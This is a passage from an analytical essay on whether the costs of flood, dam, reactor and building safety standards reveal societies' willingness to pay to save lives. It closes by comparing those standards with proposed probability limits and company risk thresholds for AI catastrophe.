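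Such league tables also have more general weaknesses. Published analyses can cover measures that nobody adopted, so a high figure may describe a proposal that a government rejected. A median counts a small programme as much as one that costs billions. The figures also depend on how analysts treat delay. A rule that costs $1 million now and prevents one cancer death in 30 years has a cost per life of $1 million without discounting, but $4.3 million if the analyst discounts future deaths at 5% a year. In 1998 the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling made similar criticisms of an earlier table by the economist John Morrall, which included rules that had never taken effect.

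More recent values for road and flood deaths are much closer together. *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries* reports a survey of 8,002 people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Respondents chose between routes that differed in cost, travel time and crash risk, and their choices implied a VSL of €6.2 million. Kind's flood study estimated about €7 million from a survey of Dutch households. The surveys differ in method, date and country, so the comparison could miss a small premium for floods, but a premium of several times the road value is unlikely.

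Differences between countries can be larger than this. Britain's official value for preventing a road death was about £1.65 million in 2009 prices, roughly half the American one. Jones-Lee and Spackman attribute much of the gap to the use of workplace data in the United States, where analysts infer the value from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. People usually demand more money to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. In a league table, a difference between an American workplace rule and a British railway project may therefore reflect different valuation methods.

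### Asking people to choose

Surveys can hold the number of deaths constant and change only how the deaths are grouped. In 1984 Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although Rheinberger and Treich note that reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

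Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of this kind. In 13 of them, people preferred the option with the greater chance of many deaths at once, or cared more about preventing frequent small accidents. Three results show aversion to large accidents, and three are mixed.

Some of the 13 are weaker evidence than they appear. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease. Sharing it equally would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. Either way, the expected toll is ten deaths. All but one respondent chose to share equally, which counts as accepting catastrophe because it makes the toll more variable. But the difference is slight, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths if the serum is shared equally and 2.96 if it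 all goes to the northerners. Respondents also judged the option they chose to be the fairer one almost every time, so their choices were probably about fairness.

Wording can also reverse the result. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes. One would certainly leave 400 dead, and the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when the same outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. In a later experiment that gave both descriptions together, 43% chose the certain outcome.

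Hammerton and colleagues (1982) provide the clearest evidence of aversion to multiple deaths among ordinary respondents, in *Equity and Public Risk*. They asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each member. The second option has a 26% chance of killing two or more people, and 100 of the 118 chose the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of their 53 respondents preferred the independent risks.

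Officials seem more averse to large accidents than the public. Hubert and colleagues found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators responsible for local safety. In a Swedish study of traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues, members of the public preferred preventing frequent single deaths to preventing large accidents. The Swedish administrators were divided, with about 40% favouring each option and 20% having no preference. This difference between officials and the public might help explain why some official rules give large accidents extra weight that the public hasn't asked for, but the French sample is too small to settle the question.

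Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, tested the trade-off with road accidents that differed in frequency and number of deaths. Respondents' answers fitted a scale on which the badness of an accident that kills N people is N^0.84, so an accident that kills six people counts as much as 4.5 accidents that kill one person each. Asked for their reasons, respondents said they held the authorities responsible for repeated small accidents and regarded rare large ones as bad luck.

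Most of the choices in these studies put fewer than 1,000 people at risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared three problems with the same expected toll of 200 deaths. The first would certainly kill 200 people, the second had a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third had a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. He argued that the third deserves priority, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Rheinberger and Treich nevertheless place his survey, which included tolls of up to 200 million, among those that found no aversion to catastrophe. They suggest that people may struggle to grasp very large numbers of deaths, so a hypothetical answer about 200 million may be weak evidence of what those people would want on reflection.

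### Number of deaths, or dread and lack of control

A fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987 and led London Underground to commission research on the value of safety. In 1994 the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people, in 30 small groups, whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. All the participants travelled both by Underground and by car. Only 20% agreed, and 67% disagreed.

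The researchers then offered two programmes that would save the same number of lives. Preventing small accidents was the choice of 46% of respondents, while 23% preferred to prevent large ones and 31% considered the programmes equally good. The researchers also varied the number of deaths prevented in small accidents until each person was indifferent between the programmes. On average, people valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident.

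That average was misleading. Suppose one person values A at twice B, and another values B at twice A. The average ratio is 1.25 whether we divide A by B or B by A, so each appears to be worth more than the other. A better method is to score each person's preferred option as 1 and the other as a fraction, then compare the mean scores. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, this lowers the figure for large Underground accidents from 0.98 to 0.79. Some respondents had doubted that money could prevent such unpredictable accidents, so part of the difference reflects those doubts and not how bad they thought the deaths would be.

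In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) reported a substantial premium for Underground safety over road safety. They attributed all of it to control, voluntariness and responsibility rather than to large accidents. With the original averaging method, people valued preventing a death in a small Underground accident 1.51 times as much as preventing a road death. The revised method reduced this to 1.16, so most of the premium for context also disappeared.

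*Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2002) compared how much people valued preventing deaths on railways, in fires and on roads. In a 1998 study of 130 people, only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to favour rail safety. Respondents valued preventing a rail death 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death. Soon afterwards, a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and was widely reported. In a follow-up study of 150 people, the share who favoured rail because of large accidents rose only to 23%. The ratio rose to 1.00, and to 1.16 among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train.

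The largest of these studies did find that people valued preventing each death slightly more when the accident was larger. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, interviewed 1,033 people face to face and surveyed 1,957 online. The table shows how much respondents valued preventing different deaths, relative to preventing the death of one responsible passenger in a train accident.

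| Cause of death | Relative value |
|---|---|
| Large collision after a signal failure | 1.18 |
| Large accident with a fire in a tunnel | 1.11 |
| Responsible passenger trips and falls from a platform | 0.86 |
| Adult trespasser takes a short cut | 0.41 |
| Drunk passenger falls from a platform | 0.33 |

The size of the accident raised the value by less than a fifth, while the victim's responsibility could lower it by two-thirds. The interviews and the internet survey gave very similar results, although Jones-Lee and Spackman have serious doubts about internet surveys because a later one produced many implausible answers about injuries.

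Nuclear accidents are the strongest exception. Itaoka and colleagues asked people to choose between energy policies with different costs and risks, including nuclear accidents expected to kill 4,000 to 20,000 people. Respondents paid attention to how many deaths an accident would cause and largely ignored its probability. Rheinberger and Treich connect this with dread and lack of control, which are weaker for road accidents. The study therefore can't show how much of the aversion came from the number of deaths and how much from the accidents being nuclear. People also may not pay much more to prevent the accidents they dread. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that people dread rail accidents considerably more than road accidents but will pay little extra to prevent them, possibly because the risk of a rail accident is already so low.

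It can be rational to be more averse to sudden mass deaths than to the same number of deaths spread over time. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic compared the two using simulations in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*. The sudden loss left the population smaller in the long run, especially when it killed young people who would otherwise have had children. This is a reason to give sudden losses more weight, though it doesn't show that regulators do.

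### The hazards side by side

The next table converts the implied costs from the earlier sections to approximate 2025 dollars, using general inflation and exchange rates of $1.15 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound. The conversions could be wrong by 10% or 20%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The figures for the Portland building, the spillway and the portable generator come from invented or composite examples, and the figure for filtered vents depends on an assumed accident size.

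| Measure | Deaths in one event | Cost per life saved | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety, British official value and four-country survey | Usually 1 or 2 | $3 million to $8 million | Country and valuation method |
| Los Angeles apartments, required | A few per building | Below zero | Size of the avoided damage |
| Portland brick building | 2 on average | $1 million to $68 million | Occupancy, discount rate and avoided damage |
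| Dutch dikes where economics decides | 410 in Flevoland | Up to $11 million in 2011 and $23 million in 2050 | Property damage, and the value assumed for a life |
| "Hot spot" in the western Alblasserwaard, required | 1,900 | $45 million to $95 million | The standard it would otherwise have had |
| Groningen sea dike, required | 16 | $110 million to $480 million | Discount rate and future damage |
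| Spillway enlarged to take the largest possible flood | 10 | $30 million to $550 million | Probability of that flood |
| Portable generator at a reactor | 580, from cancer | $5 million to $16 million | Discount rate |
| Filtered vents at reactors, refused | At least 290, from cancer | $180 million to $285 million | Discount rate and accident size |
| American reactor-safety rules, Cohen's estimate | Varies | About $6 billion | Accident frequency |

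The cost per life doesn't rise steadily with the number of people who would die at once. The Groningen dike costs more per life than the one in the Alblasserwaard, where a flood would kill over a hundred times as many people. Several of the highest costs per life come from strict limits that protect few people or remove a risk that is already small. The filtered vents would have been among the most expensive measures, and the American commissioners declined to require them.

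The Alblasserwaard is the clearest case of a government paying extra because many could die. It paid two to four times the official value of a life. Cohen's estimate for reactors is the main evidence for a much larger premium. If accidents were ten times as frequent as he assumed, the cost would still be about $600 million per life. But that spending also reflects dread of radiation and the wish to avoid contaminated land. In addition, the price the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for radiation dose gives no extra weight to accidents that kill many people.

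## Whether a safety standard shows what a society is willing to pay

In 1956 van Dantzig considered estimating the value of a life from what the state pays, or makes its citizens pay, to abolish unguarded railway crossings and to prevent accidents in factories and on the roads. He observed that the sums per life were very large in a few cases that appealed to "the public imagination", while in many others the state refused small sums that could have saved many lives.

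This is a more serious problem than ordinary variation. Suppose a state spends 1 million guilders per life on railway crossings but refuses to spend 20,000 per life on road safety. The first decision implies that a life is worth at least 1 million, and the second that it is worth less than 20,000. No single value fits both decisions, and an average of the two figures would fit neither. Van Dantzig also objected on moral grounds to using the prevailing average. The dikes called for a conscious decision, so he wanted a figure that people could defend and use again in later cases.

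Later writers have raised similar doubts. The economists Viscusi and Gayer give examples of behavioural and political biases shaping government policy. *Prevention, precaution and resilience*, a paper from Delft, questions whether the decisions analysts use to infer a value of life were about saving lives.

### Five conditions

A standard's implied cost per life saved is a reasonable measure of willingness to pay if the people who set the standard knew what it would cost and how much risk it would remove, answered to those who would pay for it, enforced it, and could revise it later.

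Legislators who pass a safety rule before anyone has estimated its cost have not agreed to that cost. Even when they have an estimate, they may not notice the choices behind it, such as the interest rate. Van Dantzig warned that part of the decision about safety "hides itself behind the selection of these constants".

What a safety standard shows about willingness to pay depends on how much the decision-makers believed at the time that it would reduce risk. Officials who spend $10 million a year expecting to prevent one death a year have accepted a price of $10 million per life. If the hazard turns out to be ten times rarer than they thought, the measure costs $100 million per life, but that higher figure results from their misjudging the hazard and doesn't show what they were willing to pay.

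The third condition fails when someone else pays. Before Katrina, the federal government paid 70% of the cost of the main New Orleans levee project and local agencies paid 30%. A local board that supported works costing $10 million per life saved would have committed only $3 million per life of its own money. A city council that orders landlords to strengthen their buildings may spend none of its own money.

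A rule that nobody enforces costs little, whatever its text implies. If nobody can revise a rule, it reflects the preferences of the people who wrote it, perhaps decades ago.

### How disasters tighten rules

Governments often write safety rules soon after a disaster, when they have little time to work out costs and risks. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event, because it draws attention to a problem and often leads people to press for solutions. *After Disaster* (Birkland) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over clean-up rules. The Three Mile Island accident, whose effects were harder to see, had less concrete results because nuclear politics were already polarised. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most focusing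 events change which issues dominate the agenda, and that interest groups often try to widen or contain the debate.

More attention doesn't always lead to stricter standards. Birkland's lecture slides, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, summarise testimony to Congress on earthquakes and hurricanes. At hearings about a particular disaster, witnesses mainly discussed relief. At hearings not tied to a particular event, testimony on earthquakes was mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards, but testimony on hurricanes was still mainly about relief.

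Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes how public concern about a danger can reinforce itself. People judge a danger to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. Some then adopt the fear because others seem to hold it, and some express it to keep others' approval. Each person who expresses concern makes the danger seem more real to the next. Activists can set off such a cascade deliberately, sometimes with good results and sometimes with bad. Kuran and Sunstein propose giving civil servants more protection from mass demands for new rules and creating a scientific database of risks for the public.

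If a cascade has made people believe a danger is ten times greater than it is, the resulting rule will overstate their willingness to pay by about the same factor. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object that demands for regulation also express people's cultural values, which expert cost-benefit analysis can hide. On this view a strict rule may not be a mistake, but part of the money pays for something other than saving lives, so dividing the whole cost by the deaths avoided would still overstate what people will pay to save a life.

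Fear of liability also encourages extra protection. An engineer may be sued over a structure that fails, but rarely over one that was stronger than necessary. This pressure is weaker for American levees, because a 1928 federal law shields the government from claims for flood damage. In 2008, a judge cited that protection in dismissing a suit over the failed canal walls in New Orleans.

### New Orleans after Katrina

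Hurricane Katrina breached the defences of New Orleans in about 50 places on 29 August 2005 and flooded some 80% of the city. Early counts put the deaths at over 1,800, about as many as in the Dutch flood of 1953. The National Hurricane Center has since lowered the total to 1,392 across the affected states. The storm killed 520 people directly, 341 of them in Louisiana, and another 565 indirectly, mostly through heart disease. The cause of the remaining 307 deaths is unknown. The centre estimates the damage at $125 billion.

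The city's earlier defences also followed a disaster, Hurricane Betsy in 1965. Congress ordered protection against the most severe storm "reasonably characteristic of the region", which the Army Corps of Engineers expected about once in 200 years. Congress set a lower standard after Katrina, according to The Lens' *New Orleans' flood protection system* (2014). Its June 2006 law authorised the protection needed for "participation in the National Flood Insurance Program" (quoted in Park, 2014, *Greater New Orleans Hurricane and Storm Damage Risk Reduction System*). That means withstanding a storm surge with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year.

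The programme cost $14.6 billion, according to *The Greater New Orleans Hurricane and Strom Damage Risk Reduction System* (Autin, 2025). It reduces the risk for over a million residents, according to the Flood Protection Authority's *Hurricane Storm Damage Risk Reduction System*. The Associated Press (2022) put upkeep at about $33 million a year for the two local authorities that maintain it. Park's breakdown of the construction money includes $4.2 billion that did not go towards a higher standard, but towards repairing the old system, restoring it to its design height and finishing the parts that Congress had authorised before Katrina.

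At 4% interest, construction and upkeep cost about $617 million a year. *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008) puts direct flood damage to property in greater New Orleans at nearly $28 billion. The works would pay for themselves through avoided property damage alone if they lowered the yearly chance of such a flood by 2.2 percentage points, for example from 1 in 31 to 1 in 100. Betsy and Katrina struck 40 years apart, so an original risk of about 1 in 31 is plausible. In that case the implied cost per life saved is about zero, and we cannot infer from the decision to build what value Congress put on a life.

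The decision not to go further might tell us more. Miller, Jonkman and Van Ledden (2015), in *Risk to life due to flooding in post-Katrina New Orleans*, estimated the remaining danger in the city's central bowl, home to about 221,000 people. They assumed that 90% would leave before a flood. With the new defences, they still expected about two deaths a year on average, and between 100 and 500 in a single flood. They also worked out how strict the defences would have to be under various tests:

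| Test | Yearly flood probability it would allow |
|---|---|
| Standard set by Congress | 1 in 100 |
| Dutch method of economic optimisation | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000 |
| Dutch limit on individual risk | 1 in 4,000 |
| F-N line proposed by the Corps of Engineers | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

Miller and colleagues cite an estimate from a trainee's report that improving hurricane protection from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 would cost about $2 billion. They divide this sum by the deaths avoided in a single year and get $1.5 billion, which is easy to mistake for a cost per life. At 4% interest, the works would cost $80 million a year and prevent about 1.25 deaths a year, which is $64 million per life before subtracting avoided damage.

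The improvement would cut the yearly chance of a hurricane flood by 0.008, so it would pay for itself if a flood caused more than $10 billion of damage. Katrina's flood caused more than $20 billion of damage in the city. On these figures the implied cost per life saved is below zero, yet Congress left the standard at 1 in 100. It is far more likely that at least one of the five conditions failed than that Congress put a negative value on saving lives. The cost estimate also dates from 2008, after the decision, and may be much too low. If the work cost $10 billion and a flood caused $20 billion of damage, the cost per life saved would be about $190 million, which many governments would refuse to pay.

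### What explains the gap with the Dutch standard

The old Dutch standard for the most populous coast, 1 in 10,000, was a hundred times stricter than the 1 in 100 that Congress chose for New Orleans. Economics can explain some of the difference. *Risk-based design of flood defence systems* (Jonkman, Kok and colleagues, 2009) applied the Dutch economic method to New Orleans and found that a standard stricter than 1 in 100 could be justified in the densely populated centre. The optimum in the table is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 4,000, which accounts for a factor of 2.5 to 10 and leaves a factor of 10 to 40 unexplained.

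Warning time doesn't explain the rest. Evacuation is an attractive alternative to higher walls because forecasters can see a hurricane coming days ahead, and about 80% of residents left before Katrina. Miller and colleagues estimate that raising the share who leave from 90% to 95% would cost $34 million and halve the expected deaths, which is about $1.4 million per life saved if the cost is one-off. But their calculation of individual risk already assumes that 90% leave, and even then the Dutch limit would require a standard of 1 in 4,000.

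The gap also does not show that Americans care less about mass drowning. The Corps of Engineers proposed an F-N line that draws on the rules for federal dams and would require a standard ten thousand times stricter than the one its engineers were told to meet. If the federal government had a single price for preventing mass deaths, it would not treat dams and levees so differently.

The politics of 2005 and 2006 explain more about why Congress chose the 1-in-100 standard. Louisiana asked for protection against Category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class. Kathleen Blanco, then governor, told The Lens that the Bush administration lost interest when the Corps began adding up the cost. Hallegatte found in 2006 that a standard cost-benefit analysis would also have rejected Category 5 protection, although accounting for climate change, indirect losses and risk aversion might reverse the result.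 Economics may therefore partly justify the refusal to fund Category 5 protection, but it doesn't explain why Congress went no higher than 1 in 100.

The city also urgently needed flood insurance. Mark Davis, who took part in the planning, said residents couldn't rebuild and businesses wouldn't come without it. Meeting the existing insurance programme's 1-in-100 threshold was cheaper and faster than building to a stricter standard. Bob Turner, an engineer at the local flood authority, said the aim of the standard was affordable insurance rather than safety. According to the National Academies' *The IPET Draft Final Report*, the Corps' own task force later called the standard "far too risky for the continued vitality of our economy", but didn't make clear how this conclusion followed from its analysis.

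What a safety standard shows about willingness to pay also depends on who would have paid for a stricter one. *Delta Blues* quotes the New Orleans journalist John McQuaid, who wrote in 2005 that flood control is a national religion in the Netherlands, but "In 49 U.S. states, it's Louisiana's problem." Most members of Congress represented taxpayers who would help pay for stronger levees but not live behind them. Dutch taxpayers also pay for dikes that protect other people, but a large share of them live behind a dike themselves.

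The Corps also built more than the 1-in-100 label suggests. At one point in St. Bernard Parish, the new floodwall is 32 feet high. Katrina's surge reached 25 feet there, and the 1-in-500 water level, without waves, is 22 feet. The Corps expects a larger surge to pass over the defences one day, and has armoured them so that they should not collapse. Local Corps officials say the design rules are stricter than those of 1965. Rick Luettich, a surge modeller on the flood authority's board, replied that added resilience doesn't give the same confidence as a system designed for a 1-in-500 storm from the start.

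### Old numbers and habitual margins

The earlier New Orleans project shows how long a standard can stay in use after the data behind it are out of date. In 1962 the Corps planned for a severe storm to prevent deaths and catastrophic damage. Its planners did a cost-benefit analysis, but Woolley and Shabman found that neither cost nor net benefit influenced the choice of storm. The Corps raised the planned structures by one or two feet after Hurricane Betsy, but did not update their design heights for new storm data after 1968.

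Hurricane Camille in 1969 was stronger than the worst storm the planners had thought possible. In 1979 the National Weather Service revised its estimates of severe storms, and a pilot study in 1993 found that the revision would raise estimated surges by one to two feet on some storm tracks. It also found that local sea level had risen by about a foot since 1929 relative to the reference level builders were using. In 1994 the Corps' local office asked to reassess the whole project, then decided that its computer model of storm surges needed more work, which took until 2004, the year before Katrina.

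Woolley and Shabman say the Corps kept the old design because it read its 1965 orders narrowly, worried about cost and delay, and wanted the same degree of protection everywhere. So keeping the old heights was not a fresh judgement that more safety wasn't worth the cost.

Regulators elsewhere have been just as slow to revise their figures. The Dutch kept the 1 in 10,000 standard for central Holland while the wealth behind the dikes multiplied, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its $1,000 price for radiation dose for two decades. *Dutch dealings with the delta* reports that people in the Netherlands worried only briefly about their own defences after Katrina. They see the protection as absolute, although some structures are weaker than they should be. People who believe they are completely safe have no reason to ask whether the next improvement is worth the money.

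Engineering habits also make it harder to tell what a government chose to buy. If engineers customarily add half a metre to every dike, floods become almost four times rarer, by van Dantzig's estimate for the Dutch coast. Taxpayers then pay for extra safety even though no official weighed its cost. Safety margins can also disappear unnoticed. The 1962 plan for New Orleans included extra height for waves, and on paper the walls were higher than even the surge from the worst possible hurricane. By 2005, sinking land and the use of the wrong reference level had left many structures lower than intended.

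### Rules also loosen

Governments sometimes relax safety standards or decline to tighten them, which suggests that existing standards are not mostly a record of past alarm. Since 2025, the Dutch minister has proposed looser limits for some dikes, New Zealand has moved to take Auckland out of its earthquake law, Portland has suspended its requirement for engineering assessments, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed to stop requiring radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". Before that, California had repeatedly extended a deadline for its hospitals, and the commission had declined to require filtered vents after Fukushima. Congress also chose a lower standard for New Orleans immediately after a catastrophe, when the theory of focusing events would lead us to expect a higher one.

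These decisions don't all show a lower willingness to pay. The Dutch proposals rest largely on new estimates that fewer people would die, so the government could value safety as much as before and still choose looser limits. Supporters of the New Zealand change emphasised how much money it would save, so that change is better evidence about willingness to pay, provided the savings and the added risk are roughly what they say.

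### The rule on paper and the money spent

Before Katrina, the law called for protecting New Orleans against a 1-in-200 storm, but the works were still unfinished when the hurricane hit in 2005. In 1965 the Army Corps of Engineers had expected to complete them by the mid-to-late 1970s for $80 million. By 2005 the estimated cost had risen to over $700 million, and the part covering Jefferson and St. Charles parishes was only 65% complete. The federal budget for water projects had not grown since 1980, and local agencies struggled to pay their share.

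A government that postpones works it could afford is in effect refusing the added safety for each year of delay, so its spending suggests a lower willingness to pay than the standard does. But delay also has other causes. In New Orleans, a court stopped some of the work in 1977 because of an inadequate environmental study, agencies had trouble acquiring land, and builders had to wait for each layer of earth to settle. In the Netherlands, most of the dike works are still to be done and the budget doesn't cover them, so it isn't yet clear how much safety the country will pay for.

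Money spent on a safety project can also go toward other goals. For two of the three main drainage canals in New Orleans, the Corps recommended gates as the cheapest reliable way to keep out a storm surge. The local levee board insisted on higher walls along the canals so that the city could keep pumping out rainwater during a storm. Congress sided with the board in the early 1990s and had the federal government pay 70% of the cost. In 2005, walls on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals gave way before the water reached the top. An analyst who divided the cost of those walls by the number of lives they were meant to save would have counted spending on drainage as spending on safety, and assumed protection that the walls didn't provide.

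Maintaining a standard also requires further spending. *$14 Billion New Orleans Flood System* (Brasuell, 2019) reported a warning from the Army Corps of Engineers that rising seas and sinking levees could make the new defences inadequate in as little as four years. In 2025 the stated aim was still protection against a 1-in-100-year storm. Congress's decision on whether to fund raising the sunken levees will be better evidence of its willingness to pay than its 2006 vote, because legislators will know the cost and will not be acting weeks or months after a disaster.

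### What a rule shows when it survives review

The strongest argument for inferring values from standards comes from rules that governments have reviewed repeatedly, knowing what they cost. Building owners, reactor operators and finance ministries have good reason to object to rules that cost too much, and residents and safety advocates to rules that are too weak. If a standard survives challenges from both sides, its cost is unlikely to be very far from what the government will accept. The recent loosening supports this argument because it shows that governments do drop rules that seem too expensive.

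Repeated reviews also make a choice easier to interpret. In the invented town with the embankment, a second tenfold cut in risk would have cost €85 million per life saved. If three successive councils knew that price and refused to pay it, their refusal would be hard to attribute to one council's panic or ignorance.

The argument is much weaker once the town has built the dike. Relaxing the standard would then save only on upkeep and later works, so a council might keep it even if it would not pay to build the dike again. Well-organised groups can also protect a rule when the people who pay for it hardly notice the cost. A review is therefore the best evidence of what a society is willing to pay when much of the spending is still to come and the people who will pay take part in the decision, as when the Dutch minister refused the northern islands a stricter standard.

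The table shows how the main rules in each field score on the five conditions. The scores are rough judgements from the cases described so far, and adding them up would be misleading because a single failed condition can undo the inference. New Orleans would score worse than the Dutch dikes on every condition except enforcement. It would do no worse there because the Corps finished the system that Congress ordered after Katrina.

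| Condition | Dutch dikes | American dams | Strengthening old buildings | American reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the cost | Mostly: a national study priced the works, but costs have risen | Partly: agencies price each project, but the largest-possible-flood rule ignores cost | Partly: Portland had estimates, but few governments check before they act | Mostly: for changes to existing plants, except those needed for "adequate protection" |
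| Knew the risk reduction | Mostly: from flood simulations, with wide margins of error | Poorly: estimates for the largest possible flood differ by a factor of up to 1,000 | Partly: results depend on rare earthquakes and on who is inside | Partly: accident frequencies are uncertain |
| Answered to those who pay | Mostly: taxpayers pay and many live behind dikes | Partly: for federal dams, less so for private ones | Poorly: owners and tenants pay | Poorly: operators and their customers pay |
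| Enforced the rule | Partly: most of the work remains | Partly: FERC can require work, while the Bureau of Reclamation treats its limits as guidelines | Unevenly: strongly in Los Angeles, hardly at all in Portland | Mostly: through licences |
| Could revise it | Mostly: the law requires a review every twelve years | Partly: the basic rainfall method dates from the 1940s | Mostly: governments have often changed rules and deadlines | Partly: revisions can take decades |

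## What these standards would require if applied to AI catastrophe

A government can apply an engineering standard to AI in two ways. It can adopt the same limit on probability, for example by requiring that the yearly chance of a catastrophe stay below 1 in 10,000. Or it can calculate what a safety measure costs per expected life saved and compare that with what it pays to save lives elsewhere. The two methods give very different answers when the event could kill everyone.

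### Copying the probability

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has made the best-known proposal for a numerical limit. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a US Senate forum, he asked only that developers prove to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. He later added figures, telling Whitworth (2025) in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year.

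At a conference Koch describes in *Germansplaining*, Russell compared a limit of 1 in 100 million per year with the risk from an asteroid. The limit agrees with the figure of 1 in 1,000,000 per century that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Koch also reports that AI exceeds the limit by a factor of 10 million, because some chief executives put the risk from AI near 1 in 10. But this compares a limit for a single year with estimates that cover many years.

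Russell's starting point is much stricter than the rules for real reactors. The American target for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per year, and large reactors have melted down about once in 4,000 reactor-years. But he requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, which is lenient for an event that would kill 8.2 billion people. Applying the same ratio to the American target would limit the risk of extinction to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year.

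The physicist Adrian Kent derived a far lower limit in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. He started from British policy on radioactive waste, which limits the yearly chance of killing about five people to 1 in a million, or 0.000005 expected deaths per year. For an accident that kills everyone to meet the same limit on expected deaths, its probability must be no more than roughly 1 in 10^15 per year. Kent thought aversion to catastrophe would justify a stricter limit.

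The table extends the standards from the earlier sections in the same way, to an event that kills all 8.2 billion people.

| Standard | Highest yearly chance of everyone's death |
|---|---|
| Individual-risk limit for American dams | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dutch individual-risk limit for floods | 1 in 100,000 |
| Bureau of Reclamation's strictest failure limit | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| American reactor goal for early deaths | 1 in 2 million |
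| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| FERC's F-N line for dams | 1 in 8 trillion |
| Kent's limit | 1 in 10^15 |
| Dutch F-N line for chemical plants | 1 in 7 × 10^22 |

The individual-risk limits are the loosest because they ignore how many people die together. If an event kills everyone, each person's risk is the chance of the event. The F-N lines are the strictest because the probability they allow keeps falling as the number of deaths grows, but regulators drew them for accidents that kill at most a few thousand people. Extended to an event that kills everyone, they give a limit of 1 in 8 trillion, and no one could check whether an AI system met it. An advocate who wants AI to be "as safe as a dam" could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 8 trillion.

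None of these limits takes account of what people would gain from AI. In slides on the economics of AI, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, asks what one-time chance of killing everyone would be worth taking for much faster growth. Under one common assumption about how people value consumption, the answer is 33%. If extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, it falls to 2% or less. It rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, because people would then be trading one risk of death for another. A 2% chance is 2 million times Russell's looser yearly limit, or 40,000 times if the risk is spread over 50 years.

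### What AI rules and companies have put in numbers

The main laws and agreements on advanced AI set no maximum probability of catastrophe. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to publish thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, but each company chooses its own. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, but they don't limit how often such an event may happen. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers and justify which risks they accept, but it sets no common limit.

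Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the most recent agreement, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in November 2026. It describes safe AI as a common responsibility. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing "where appropriate", but agreed on no common risk limit. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The Dutch government, which sets a flood probability for every dike, published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

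Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these are proxies for risk that don't state how likely or severe the harm would be. OpenAI does define severe harm as an event that kills or injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But it gives no probabilities, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

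The wording also differs between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' rules on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the additional harm expected from a model, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category without ever setting a threshold. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

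Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit:

expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack.
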